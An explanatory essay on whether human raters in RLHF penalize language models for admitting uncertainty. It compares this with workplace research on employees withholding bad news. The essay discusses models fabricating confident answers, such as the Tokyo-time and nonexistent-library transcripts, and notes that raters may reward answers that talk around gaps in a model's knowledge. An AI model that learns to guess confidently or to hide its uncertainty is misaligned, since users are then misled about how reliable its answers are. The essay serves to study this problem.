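# Do Human Feedback Raters Penalize Admitted Uncertainty the Way Organizations Punish Bad News?

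## Preference ratings, abstention and employee voice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of which response to a prompt is better. Those judgments may include a *candor penalty*, meaning that people score a response lower for admitting doubt even when it is equally correct. If so, training should make models less likely to express uncertainty. Management researchers study a similar-looking problem in organizations, where employees who expect trouble for reporting bad news learn to keep it to themselves.

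Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, illustrate the worry with a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, which was Harrisburg. One response is State College, another is "I'm not confident enough to answer," and a third, between the two, is "I'm not sure, but I think it was State College." Suppose the rater choosing among them does not know the answer and has no time to look it up. A wrong answer is arguably worse for a user than no answer, but this rater cannot tell that State College is wrong. Nahar and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer the concrete answer even while doubting it, and that a model trained on such choices may learn that guessing is rewarded more than abstaining. The example is hypothetical, and each step in it needs its own evidence.

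Here, a *rater* is any person whose judgment of responses helps train or evaluate a model, including paid annotators, study participants and users who vote inside an app. These groups work under different instructions and have different things at stake, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

### From ratings to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and records of such comparisons are called *preference data*.

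Much of what the rater thought is lost at this point. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that even when annotators rate how much better one response is on an eight-point scale, developers have reduced the rating to a binary signal. The chosen response is also only better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert stresses, so when both answers are wrong, one is still preferred. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. The Pennsylvania record would therefore show that the rater preferred State College, but not whether the rater disliked the admission of uncertainty, wanted a city named, or believed State College was correct.

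A *reward model* is a second model that developers fit to these comparisons, so that it gives each response a single score, r. The fitting rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which the RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* sets out for this use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give A an even chance, a gap of about 0.85 in its favor gives it a 70% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. To fit the reward model, the developers adjust it until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. So if raters pick the guess over the abstention in 70% of similar pairs, a well-fitted reward model will score the guess about 0.85 above the abstention. Each response gets a single score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness combined,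 so strength in one can offset weakness in another.

In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, maximized the score minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. This stage can greatly amplify a mild preference among raters. In the model that maximizes R on average, the odds of guessing rather than abstaining are e^(gap/β) times the starting model's odds. With a gap of 0.85 and an illustrative β of 0.1, that factor is close to five thousand. Real training may fall far short of this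 optimum, but a 70–30 split among raters is still no reason to expect the model to guess 70% of the time.

Reward models can also pick up biases that their raters hold only weakly. When Stiennon and colleagues tested edits that improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model trained on human comparisons scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A candor penalty in a reward model therefore doesn't show that people penalize candor too. Lambert reports that many teams now use feedback from AI instead of human data. This feedback can come from an *automated judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses in a person's place, which may have penalties of its own.

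Ouyang and colleagues generally instructed their contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This should reduce how often raters judge answers they cannot check, but it relies on contractors noticing when they lack the expertise. Those who rate such items anyway must judge by something other than correctness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct their answers to annotation questions on the spot, from cues in the context. An assured tone could be one such cue. But the paper is mainly about value judgments, such as whether a response is harmful, so applying its argument to factual questions is an extrapolation.

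### Four kinds of response

The word "refusal" covers several different things in this literature, and so does "abstention". Four kinds of response need separate names.

| Kind | Example | Gives an answer? | Admits doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "State College." | Yes | No |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but I think it was State College." | Yes | Yes |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | No | Yes |
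| Policy refusal | "I can't help with that, because it could hurt someone." | No | No |

A plain answer contains no words of certainty or doubt, though a reader may well take it as confident. In an abstention, the model gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge or the information. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, uses the term the same way. In a policy refusal, the model declines to answer for ethical or safety reasons, whether or not it knows the answer.

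*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention much more broadly, as any refusal to answer, and includes both expressed uncertainty and refusal of harmful requests. That definition suits a survey of methods that keep models from answering when they should not, but it is too broad for finding out what raters dislike. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rated ethics-based refusals substantially lower than ordinary responses. Researchers who pool those refusals with "I don't know" risk mistaking irritation at being lectured for a dislike of expressed uncertainty.

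Another problem is how to classify hedged answers. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, includes one system that mostly hedged when the reports did not contain the answer. This system seems to abstain correctly if hedges count as abstentions, but seems to answer unsupported questions with confidence if they count as answers. Researchers also can't rely on software to classify the responses without checking it, because an automated judge's labels for abstention matched human verdicts in only 45 of 80 unanswerable cases.

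### Which response is the silence?

*Employee voice* means raising suggestions or concerns with people in power at work, with the aim of improving matters. Researchers call it *promotive* when the employee offers an idea for improvement and *prohibitive* when the employee points to a problem or danger. *Employee silence* means deliberately withholding such information, not merely having nothing to report. Even an employee who talks a lot can be silent in this sense.

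Abstention, despite its name, is more like an employee speaking up than staying quiet, because it gives the user the unwelcome news that they won't get an answer, at least from this model. The closest match is prohibitive voice, in which employees raise concerns about problems. A fluent guess is more like silence, since it leaves out what the user most needed to know, that the answer may be wrong. A hedged answer attempts the task and also conveys the doubt, somewhat like an employee who hands in a report and flags one figure as shaky. Policy refusals fall outside this comparison because they resemble an employee declining an order on principle, which is different from both voice and silence.

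The comparison between model abstention and employee voice is loose in several places. Employees who stay silent do so deliberately, but a model that guesses may have no usable signal of its own doubt, in which case it withholds nothing. Employees typically raise faults in a plan, a product or a superior's decision, whereas an abstaining model reports a limit of its own, which is closer to admitting incompetence than to raising an alarm. A paid annotator who reads "I don't know" also does not see his or her own decisions challenged, as a manager might. The two settings do share an incentive, because someone with power over rewards judges the message, and messages of that kind then become more or less common. How often managers actually punish speaking up is an empirical question that the definitions do not settle.

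### The strong hypothesis and its rival

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) asserts the strong form of the hypothesis, that human raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty or say 'I don't know.'" The claim covers both hedged answers and abstentions, with no exception for particular raters or instructions. DeVilling also writes that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF.

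DeVilling offers little evidence for so broad a claim. DeVilling cites Stiennon and colleagues for the claim that raters consistently prefer assertive text to hedged text. But their labelers compared short summaries, mainly of Reddit posts, and scored some of them for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The main text of that study reports no comparison of hedged and assertive wording. For the claim that rewarding "I don't know" makes models seem less helpful, DeVilling cites *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which discusses how truthful systems might be defined, evaluated, governed and built, and is not an experiment with raters. DeVilling also presents two transcripts. In one, a commercial model states the current time in Tokyo and admits only when challenged that it has no real-time data. In the other, a coding assistant writes code for a library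 that does not exist. Both are good examples of overconfidence, but neither involves a rater. DeVilling acknowledges that the paper is conceptual and calls its examples "illustrative, not evaluative".

The behavior is well documented. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), so their hedges were somewhat informative, but their *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was evidently poor. This doesn't show that raters are the cause, since models could have picked up the habit from their initial training text or from tests that give no credit for abstaining.

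Some evidence points in the opposite direction. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their labelers to reward epistemic humility, and noticed that the trained model sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the labelers rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. A suspicion and a few examples are not much stronger evidence than DeVilling's transcripts. If the suspicion is right, though, the penalty for admitting uncertainty depends at least partly on what developers ask of raters, and RLHF does not by itself produce it.

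The rival view is that raters penalize unhelpfulness rather than candor. "I don't know" doesn't help someone who asks for a country's capital. Nahar and colleagues lean toward this view when they suggest that satisfaction may depend on how much users value a definitive response. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations, so a labeler who ranked an abstention last may just have been following instructions.

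Many abstentions also deserve a low mark. In KGHaluBench, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer 49.67% of the questions. One system in MARO refused 18 of 90 answerable questions, and in about half of such cases it had retrieved at least one passage that supported an answer. But abstaining can be valuable. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B score the same on breadth of knowledge in KGHaluBench, but Llama abstained more often and gave false information on 30.00% of questions, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. A rater who sees one response at a time and cannot check it can hardly tell whether an abstention was prudent or unnecessary.

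### What a fair test needs

The two views make different predictions about hedged answers. If raters punish candor, adding "I'm not sure" to an answer should lower its score even when the answer stays the same. If they punish only unhelpfulness, the addition should cost little, because the user still gets the answer. A fair test therefore presents the same answer with and without the admission, and the experimenter must know whether the answer is correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built such a test for reward models rather than people. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" and set out the order that an unbiased scorer with some competence at the task should follow:

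correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

By this standard, a scorer can reasonably rate a correct answer somewhat lower for hedging, since needless doubt makes it less useful. Wrong answers are a better test because admitting uncertainty should improve them, so a scorer that rates a wrong answer higher when it is stated without hedging is rewarding concealment.

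This ordering assumes that the scorer can tell correct answers from wrong ones, which a human rater often cannot. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A rater can therefore reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error, and may mark the answer down for that reason rather than for admitting uncertainty. So experimenters also need to establish what the raters know, for instance by giving the correct answer to only some of them.

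Abstentions are harder to test because removing the admission from "I don't know" leaves no answer to compare. The best available substitute is to compare the abstention with answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong, and to vary how much help it offers. KGHaluBench recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also explains where the user could find reliable information. If raters score constructive abstention much higher than a bare "I don't know", much of the penalty for the bare version was for its lack of help.

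## What happens to employees who bring bad news

The comparison between raters and managers depends on two claims about workplaces. The first is that managers treat employees worse for raising problems. The second is that employees come to expect this and keep problems to themselves. Evidence for the first includes experiments in which researchers varied an employee's message and recorded how people judged the employee. Evidence for the second comes mostly from employees' own reports, and some related experiments suggest that people would hold back bad news even if nobody ever punished them for it.

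### How managers judge a challenge

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) divides employee voice into *challenging voice*, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, and *supportive voice*, which aims to defend them. A shift leader who argues for scrapping the restaurant's ordering system is using challenging voice, while one who argues for keeping it is using supportive voice. Both are speaking up, so that alone can't explain any difference in how managers treat them.

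Burris ran three studies, which the Institute for Public Relations has summarized. The first was a field study of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Managers who used more supportive voice tended to get better performance ratings from their supervisors, and those who used more challenging voice tended to get worse ones. This is a correlation, and it may instead arise because people who are doing badly at a job find more in it to object to.

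The second study addressed this problem with an experiment. Burris asked 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals to act as managers and evaluate an employee who, in the materials they read, spoke up in either a challenging or a supportive way. They rated the challenging employee as a poorer performer, less loyal and more threatening than the supportive one, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. The employee had no track record that could explain the lower ratings. But 45 people is a small sample, and evaluating an employee from written materials is not much like managing one.

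In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates acted as managers of a small bookstore chain and planned how to supply its new music department. Leaders gave lower performance ratings to members who challenged more, and endorsed their suggestions less. The Institute lists voice type among what Burris measured in this exercise. If he did not also assign it to members, this result is also a correlation, though from a controlled setting.

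Burris also reports that perceived threat and perceived loyalty mediated these effects, "but in different ways". That is, the type of voice predicted how threatening or disloyal the employee seemed, which in turn predicted the rating. This is the best evidence available on why managers give challengers lower ratings, but it is weaker than the evidence that they do, because in the paper experiment Burris varied the type of voice and only measured perceived threat. The link from threat to the rating is therefore a correlation.

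These studies compared challengers with supporters, but not with employees who stayed silent. They therefore can't show whether an employee who notices a problem would be safer saying nothing, which matters a lot for the two-step story. Also, adopting a challenger's idea involves work and risk, while agreeing with a supporter means carrying on as before, so a manager could reasonably be slower to endorse the challenge. It is harder to justify the challenger's lower performance rating this way.

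NC State's *Why do leaders like bootlickers* (2025) reports similar findings about empowerment, roughly how much authority leaders give an employee. The researchers combined a scenario experiment with a field study that collected data from several sources at different times. In the experiment, they randomly assigned participants to one of six descriptions of an employee, according to AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*. Leaders saw challenging voice as a threat and empowered employees who used it less. They took supportive voice as a sign that the employee shared their goals, and empowered those employees more. In the AlphaGalileo article, the researcher Kirkman sums up the result as managers favoring "bootlickers over boat-rockers". The researchers also expected that challengers who helped the leader in other ways would seem less threatening, and they report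 that they "mostly" found support for their predictions.

Managers differ in how they react, however. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managers who doubt their own ability to do the job. In a field study, these managers asked for input less often, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, Fast and colleagues made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants sought less input and gave worse evaluations to an employee who spoke up, apparently to protect their egos. If so, part of the penalty comes from the manager's insecurity, and a more confident manager would penalize the same message less.

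Maryland Smith's *The Unintended Consequences of Asking for Employee Input* (2022) describes a field study and an experiment, with nearly 1,000 professionals in the United States and India. The more managers asked for input, the less likely they were to reward employees for giving it. The researchers' explanation is that managers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will turn out well, so they reward initiative instead, and an employee who answers a request seems to have shown less of it. This is a missing reward rather than a punishment, since nothing in the result implies that managers rated employees who answered below those who kept quiet.

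A good relationship with the boss doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* reports that employees who felt close to their leaders didn't raise more concerns, and that leaders weren't more receptive to concerns from employees they felt close to. The researchers had expected closeness to increase both.

### Suggestions and warnings

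Organizations don't punish voice in general. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found a moderate positive association between constructive voice as a whole and job performance. That association was no longer statistically significant after accounting for how well employees did their core tasks and how much they helped out beyond them. So people who speak up may get good marks largely because they are good employees in other respects, and speaking up itself seems to add little.

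Chamberlin and colleagues get a different result when they separate the two forms of voice. Employees who suggest improvements (promotive voice) tend to have better job performance, while those who warn about problems (prohibitive voice) tend to have worse performance. Over a third of the predictors of voice had significantly different associations with the two forms, including leader openness and *psychological safety*, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it.

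These are correlations, and the negative one has at least two possible explanations. Managers may mark people down for delivering warnings, or people in failing projects may have more to warn about and also perform worse, in which case the warning itself does them no harm. Burris's paper experiment makes the first explanation more believable but doesn't establish it, because his categories are different from these. A proposal to replace the ordering system, for example, is promotive because it offers an improvement and challenging because it attacks current practice. Burris's results suggest that such a proposal should hurt whoever makes it, while the meta-analysis suggests that proposals usually go along with good performance. Perhaps most promotive suggestions are modest and threaten nobody, but neither source settles this.

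An abstention is more like a warning than a suggestion, so the result for prohibitive voice is the one that applies to raters, though only by analogy.

There is also large-scale evidence that speaking up can benefit employees. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* covers 7,578 employees of a national restaurant chain and their 335 general managers. The researchers asked both sides how much each employee spoke up, and compared the answers with performance ratings and involuntary turnover. Employees did well when both sides agreed that they spoke up a lot, and when their manager rated them higher on speaking up than they rated themselves. They did badly when they rated themselves higher than their manager did.

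This is hard to reconcile with a general penalty for voice. It fits better with the idea that employees gain when their manager notices and credits what they say. But the managers both judged employees' voice and controlled the outcomes, so a manager who already liked someone may have remembered more helpful comments from that person and also rated them higher. The study also used a single measure of upward voice aimed at improvement, and a positive average could easily hide a penalty for warnings.

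### Reluctance without a boss

People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even before anyone has reacted to it. Psychologists call this the *MUM effect*, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which Rosen and Tesser demonstrated it. Participants thought they were there to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once, and Lester then walked in. In one condition they had heard that there was very good news for him, and in the other that there was very bad news.

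Nine participants with good news gave Lester the full message immediately, compared with two with bad news. Those with bad news took longer and more often told him to call home without saying whether the news was good or bad. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message and equally confident that they had understood it. The numbers are small, but the experiment measured behavior, and Lester was not the participants' boss.

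*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders had never met the recipient and had little reason to fear blame, but they returned more of the postcards when the message was good for the recipient than when it was bad. This difference appeared only when the message was important, and it did not appear in Madrid.

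Why people hold back is still in dispute. In a study by Bond and Anderson, also described by The Decision Lab, participants gave other people their test results. Participants who believed the other person could see them took much longer to give bad results than good ones. Those who believed they were out of sight gave both at the same speed. This suggests that people show reluctance so that the recipient won't think them callous.

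*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) concluded instead that reluctance to share bad news is not only a display for an audience. Dibble asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's score on an exam that decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text message or by email, though a display meant for an audience should be strongest face to face.

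Dibble then found that fear of distressing the friend was the best predictor of reluctance. Its standardized coefficient was 0.79, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in this fear went with a rise of 0.79 standard deviations in reluctance, with the other fears held constant. The coefficient for fear of being blamed was 0.12, and fear of making a bad impression did not reliably predict reluctance. The 0.79 probably overstates the role of kindness somewhat. Dibble assigned the good and bad news at random, but he only measured the fears, and he analyzed both groups together. Bad news raises both the fear of causing distress and the reluctance to speak, so the two would be linked to some degree even if neither caused the other. A friend is also less likely than a manager to blame the messenger.

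Even so, these experiments suggest that silence at work doesn't prove managers punish candor. If people soften bad news for friends and strangers, some would also withhold it from a perfectly fair boss. Hierarchy probably makes the silence worse. The Decision Lab describes a 1986 survey by Fulk and Mani of more than 300 employees at a public utility. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive reported distorting messages less, while those who were unclear about their own role reported distorting them more. These are correlations between survey answers, and some people who distort messages may not have admitted it, even though Fulk and Mani promised anonymity.

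### What employees expect

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 34 (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, so even some people who usually feel comfortable hold things back. Employees most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%). But 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, so suggesting improvements can feel unsafe too.

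The interviewees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
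| Worry about harming or upsetting someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Formal punishment ranks lower on this list than the comparison with raters might suggest. More interviewees worried about what others would think of them. Milliken and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because an employee who gets a bad label loses other people's trust and cooperation, which makes the job harder to do well and leads to missed promotions. They call this part of their paper speculative. The order of the reasons is also weak evidence, since each interviewee accounts for 2.5 percentage points and only one more person cited futility than retaliation.

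Some interviewees had learned from experience to keep quiet. A man at a nonprofit said that when he proposed new ideas in a meeting, senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy, and he later received unkind emails. Others had learned from what happened to colleagues, like a woman in financial services who knew how her boss had answered someone else who raised the same issue. Of the 34 who had held something back, 26 thought that coworkers knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. So one harsh reaction may silence many people who never experienced it, although interviews can't show how often that happens. The interviewees were also young and relied on memory.

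Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the rules behind such decisions. An *implicit voice theory* is a belief, which an employee takes for granted, about when speaking up is risky or out of place. Their research comprised four studies, beginning with interviews in a large corporation and then a survey to see how widely the beliefs held. Even suggestions meant to help the company ran into these beliefs. A blog note on the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), names five of them:

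- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things, and will take criticism of it personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking up.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

According to the note, these five beliefs significantly improved the researchers' ability to explain silence, beyond the explanations they already had.

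Of the five rules, the one about solid data is the most relevant to uncertainty. An employee who follows it will report a fault once there is proof, but not a suspicion that a figure is wrong. Uncertain information therefore goes unreported, often when someone could still check it easily. The employee may stay quiet without being afraid of the boss, and may even think of it as professionalism.

Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes these beliefs as internalized from employees' dealings with authority over time. If so, people may already hold them when they start a new job. Milliken and colleagues add that fear brings to mind information that confirms it, so frightened employees may overestimate the danger. Expectations of punishment are therefore a poor measure of actual punishment, and could persist for years after the punishment stops.

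Language models learn from the scores their own responses receive, not from hearing what happened to a coworker who brought bad news. Workplace research like Burris's, on how evaluators score a message, is therefore much more relevant to raters than research on what employees fear.

### Fear and futility

Voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding) are only weakly related, so whatever reduces one doesn't necessarily increase the other. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (2021), a meta-analysis, found a mean correlation of about −0.15 between them. Squaring that figure gives about 0.02, so how much people speak up accounts for roughly 2% of the differences in how much they withhold.

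Silence and voice also have different predictors. Psychological safety was more strongly related to silence, while perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will make a difference, was more strongly related to voice. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, which surveyed a panel of employees repeatedly over six months. Repeated surveys are better than a single one, but the researchers again observed employees' beliefs without changing them.

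Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Silence Golden?*, reached a similar result with 168 samples and 63,134 employees. They used dominance analysis, which estimates how much of the explained variation belongs to each predictor. Psychological safety accounted for a large share of the explained variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy accounted for a large share in voice. The two meta-analyses probably draw on some of the same studies, so they are not fully independent.

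This evidence suggests that fear matters more than futility in why people withhold information, though futility matters more for whether they speak up. The interviews are compatible with this. About as many interviewees mentioned futility as retaliation, a quarter in each case, but they also described fears of being labeled, damaging relationships and harming others. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking, because the surveys measure associations, and someone who has long kept quiet may come to describe the workplace as unsafe partly to explain their silence.

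The difference between fear and futility has a counterpart in the training formula for language models. If raters punish an admission of doubt by scoring it below a guess, training makes such admissions rarer. If raters are indifferent and score the two equally, training in the idealized case leaves the odds of admitting doubt unchanged. Removing a penalty would therefore stop training from suppressing admissions of doubt, but a model that rarely made them to begin with would make them more often only if raters also scored them higher when they were warranted.

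## How raters score an outright "I don't know"

The rater in the Pennsylvania example has to choose between a guess and an abstention without knowing the answer. In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues put 599 US adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, in a similar position. Each participant judged an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. They penalized abstentions heavily, and votes from a public chatbot site also suggest a penalty. It is less clear how much of this penalty is for candor, and whether it would persist if wrong answers had consequences for the rater.

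### Correct, false and missing answers

For each question, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct response of two short sentences, then a false version that changed important details but stayed believable. For example, when the question was whether US lawyers can lie on a client's behalf, the correct response was that they can't, and the false one was that they can "sometimes bend the truth". The third possible response was "I'm unable to answer that question."

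Participants saw one response per question and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of every response except the abstentions. The five groups differed in how often the system abstained and whether it gave a reason:

| Group | Correct, false and abstaining responses seen | Satisfaction: correct | Satisfaction: false | Satisfaction: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
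| No abstentions | 9, 9, 0 | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown |
| Rare, no reason | 8, 8, 2 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Rare, with reason | 8, 8, 2 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, no reason | 7, 7, 4 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, with reason | 7, 7, 4 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

All four groups that saw abstentions were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with abstentions. An average of 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1 means at least three-quarters of those ratings were the lowest possible.

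Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, at about 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction reflects more than perceived accuracy.

That seems right, but the result is easy to overstate. A score of 3.1 is roughly the middle of the scale, so participants on average found the false answers fairly believable. They were comparing an answer that might well be true with no answer. The result doesn't show that people prefer answers they know to be wrong, and the averages don't show how satisfied participants were with the falsehoods they spotted.

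The wording may also have made the abstentions look worse. Participants were asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", which is an odd question when there is no answer. Some may also have taken "I'm unable to answer that question" for a policy refusal rather than an "I don't know", because it gives no reason. Only the versions with a reason are clearly abstentions.

### What a stated reason changes

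The system gave one of two reasons, either that it "couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or that it "found conflicting information". Which reason participants saw made no difference. When abstentions were rare, giving a reason raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The first increase was 0.51 points larger than the second (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.81), so a reason seems to help more when abstentions are rare. Without a reason, frequency made no difference, perhaps because the ratings had little room to fall.

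It is unclear why reasons stop helping. Nahar and colleagues considered whether a reason works by making the system seem surer of its decision to abstain, but reasons did not reliably change how confident the system appeared. Repetition may have weakened the reasons, since participants in the frequent group read each stock phrase twice, and "conflicting information" may sound like an excuse the second time. If so, a reason specific to the question might keep working for longer, but the experiment did not include one.

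Even a rare abstention with a reason scored 1.08 points below a false answer. The reason had closed about two-fifths of the gap.

Research on policy refusals gives some idea of which other wordings might help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants rate responses to potentially harmful requests. Flat refusals scored lowest. Refusals that gave a reason scored somewhat higher, particularly on transparency, and refusals that offered related information instead scored slightly below those. Refusals offering related information are closest to the constructive abstention that KGHaluBench recommends, so pointing users elsewhere may not help as much as hoped.

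Participants' favorite refusal style was "partial compliance", in which the model says something general about the topic without mentioning that it is holding back. It lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. This may be a reasonable compromise for a request that could hurt someone. For a factual question, the equivalent would be to talk around a gap in the model's knowledge without admitting it. If raters like that too, wording an answer to please them could make it less candid. But Zheng and colleagues tested only models that withhold an answer, and people may react quite differently to a model that doesn't have one.

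### Little credit for caution

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a system's answers seem more believable when it sometimes admits ignorance. Participants rated correct answers at 3.98 for accuracy when the system never abstained, and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did. False answers scored between 3.05 and 3.16 in every group. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. Participants also did not think the abstaining systems were more confident in their answers.

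However, participants had no reason to give extra credit for abstaining. As the table shows, half of the answers were false in every group, because the abstentions replaced correct and false answers in equal numbers. A model that abstains well would mostly withhold wrong answers, which would make its remaining answers more reliable. Abstaining didn't make the systems in this experiment more reliable, and nobody told participants which answers were right. So people don't assume a cautious system is more accurate, but they might still give it credit after seeing that it is.

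Abstaining did not noticeably lower participants' overall ratings of the system. After the 18 questions, participants rated the system on 13 items, such as how competent, trustworthy and useful it was. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the others on average, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Participants were neutral, on average, about the statement "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all" (3.03).

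People with a high *need for cognitive closure*, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, were an exception. They rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher overall. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, rating the correct ones only 0.72 points higher for accuracy, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need for closure. A developer who made a model answer more often to please this group would therefore expose them to mistakes they are the least likely to notice. Surprisingly, though, their satisfaction dropped no more than other people's when the system abstained on a question instead of answering it.

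The low scores for individual abstentions probably matter more for training than the stable overall rating. Raters produce preference data by comparing single responses, so any general respect they have for a system's caution would have little effect on the data.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Unlike the participants in that experiment, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, write their own prompts. They read responses from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train and test a classifier, which agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the test responses.

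The classifier separates *ethical refusals*, which correspond to policy refusals, from *technical refusals*, in which the model declines because of its own limitations. Technical refusals are the nearest thing to abstentions in this data. The last column below leaves out ties:

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
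| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

A 36% win rate is about what one should expect for a normal response if 31% of comparisons end in a tie, since two evenly matched responses would then each win about 34% or 35% of the time. The 16% win rate for technical refusals should therefore be compared with roughly 35%, not 50%. Excluding ties, technical refusals won about one vote in four. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score about 1.05 below the typical opponent's, a somewhat larger gap than in the earlier example, where raters preferred the guess 70% of the time.

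Some of those opposing responses were also refusals, which raised the refusals' overall win rate. Against normal responses, technical refusals won only 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

Pooling abstentions with policy refusals would give a win rate of about 12% and make abstentions look more unpopular than they are. People also seem harsher on policy refusals than automated judges are, according to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026).

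But "technical refusal" covers more than "I don't know". Pasch's example is a model that can't give the current gold price because it has no real-time data. The category also includes models that can't browse a web page, lack the right tool, or have too little context to respond. A user who wanted a web page summarized may be annoyed that the feature is missing and have no opinion about admitted ignorance. Pasch reports a single win rate of 16% for all these cases, so the rate for plain admissions of ignorance could be higher or lower.

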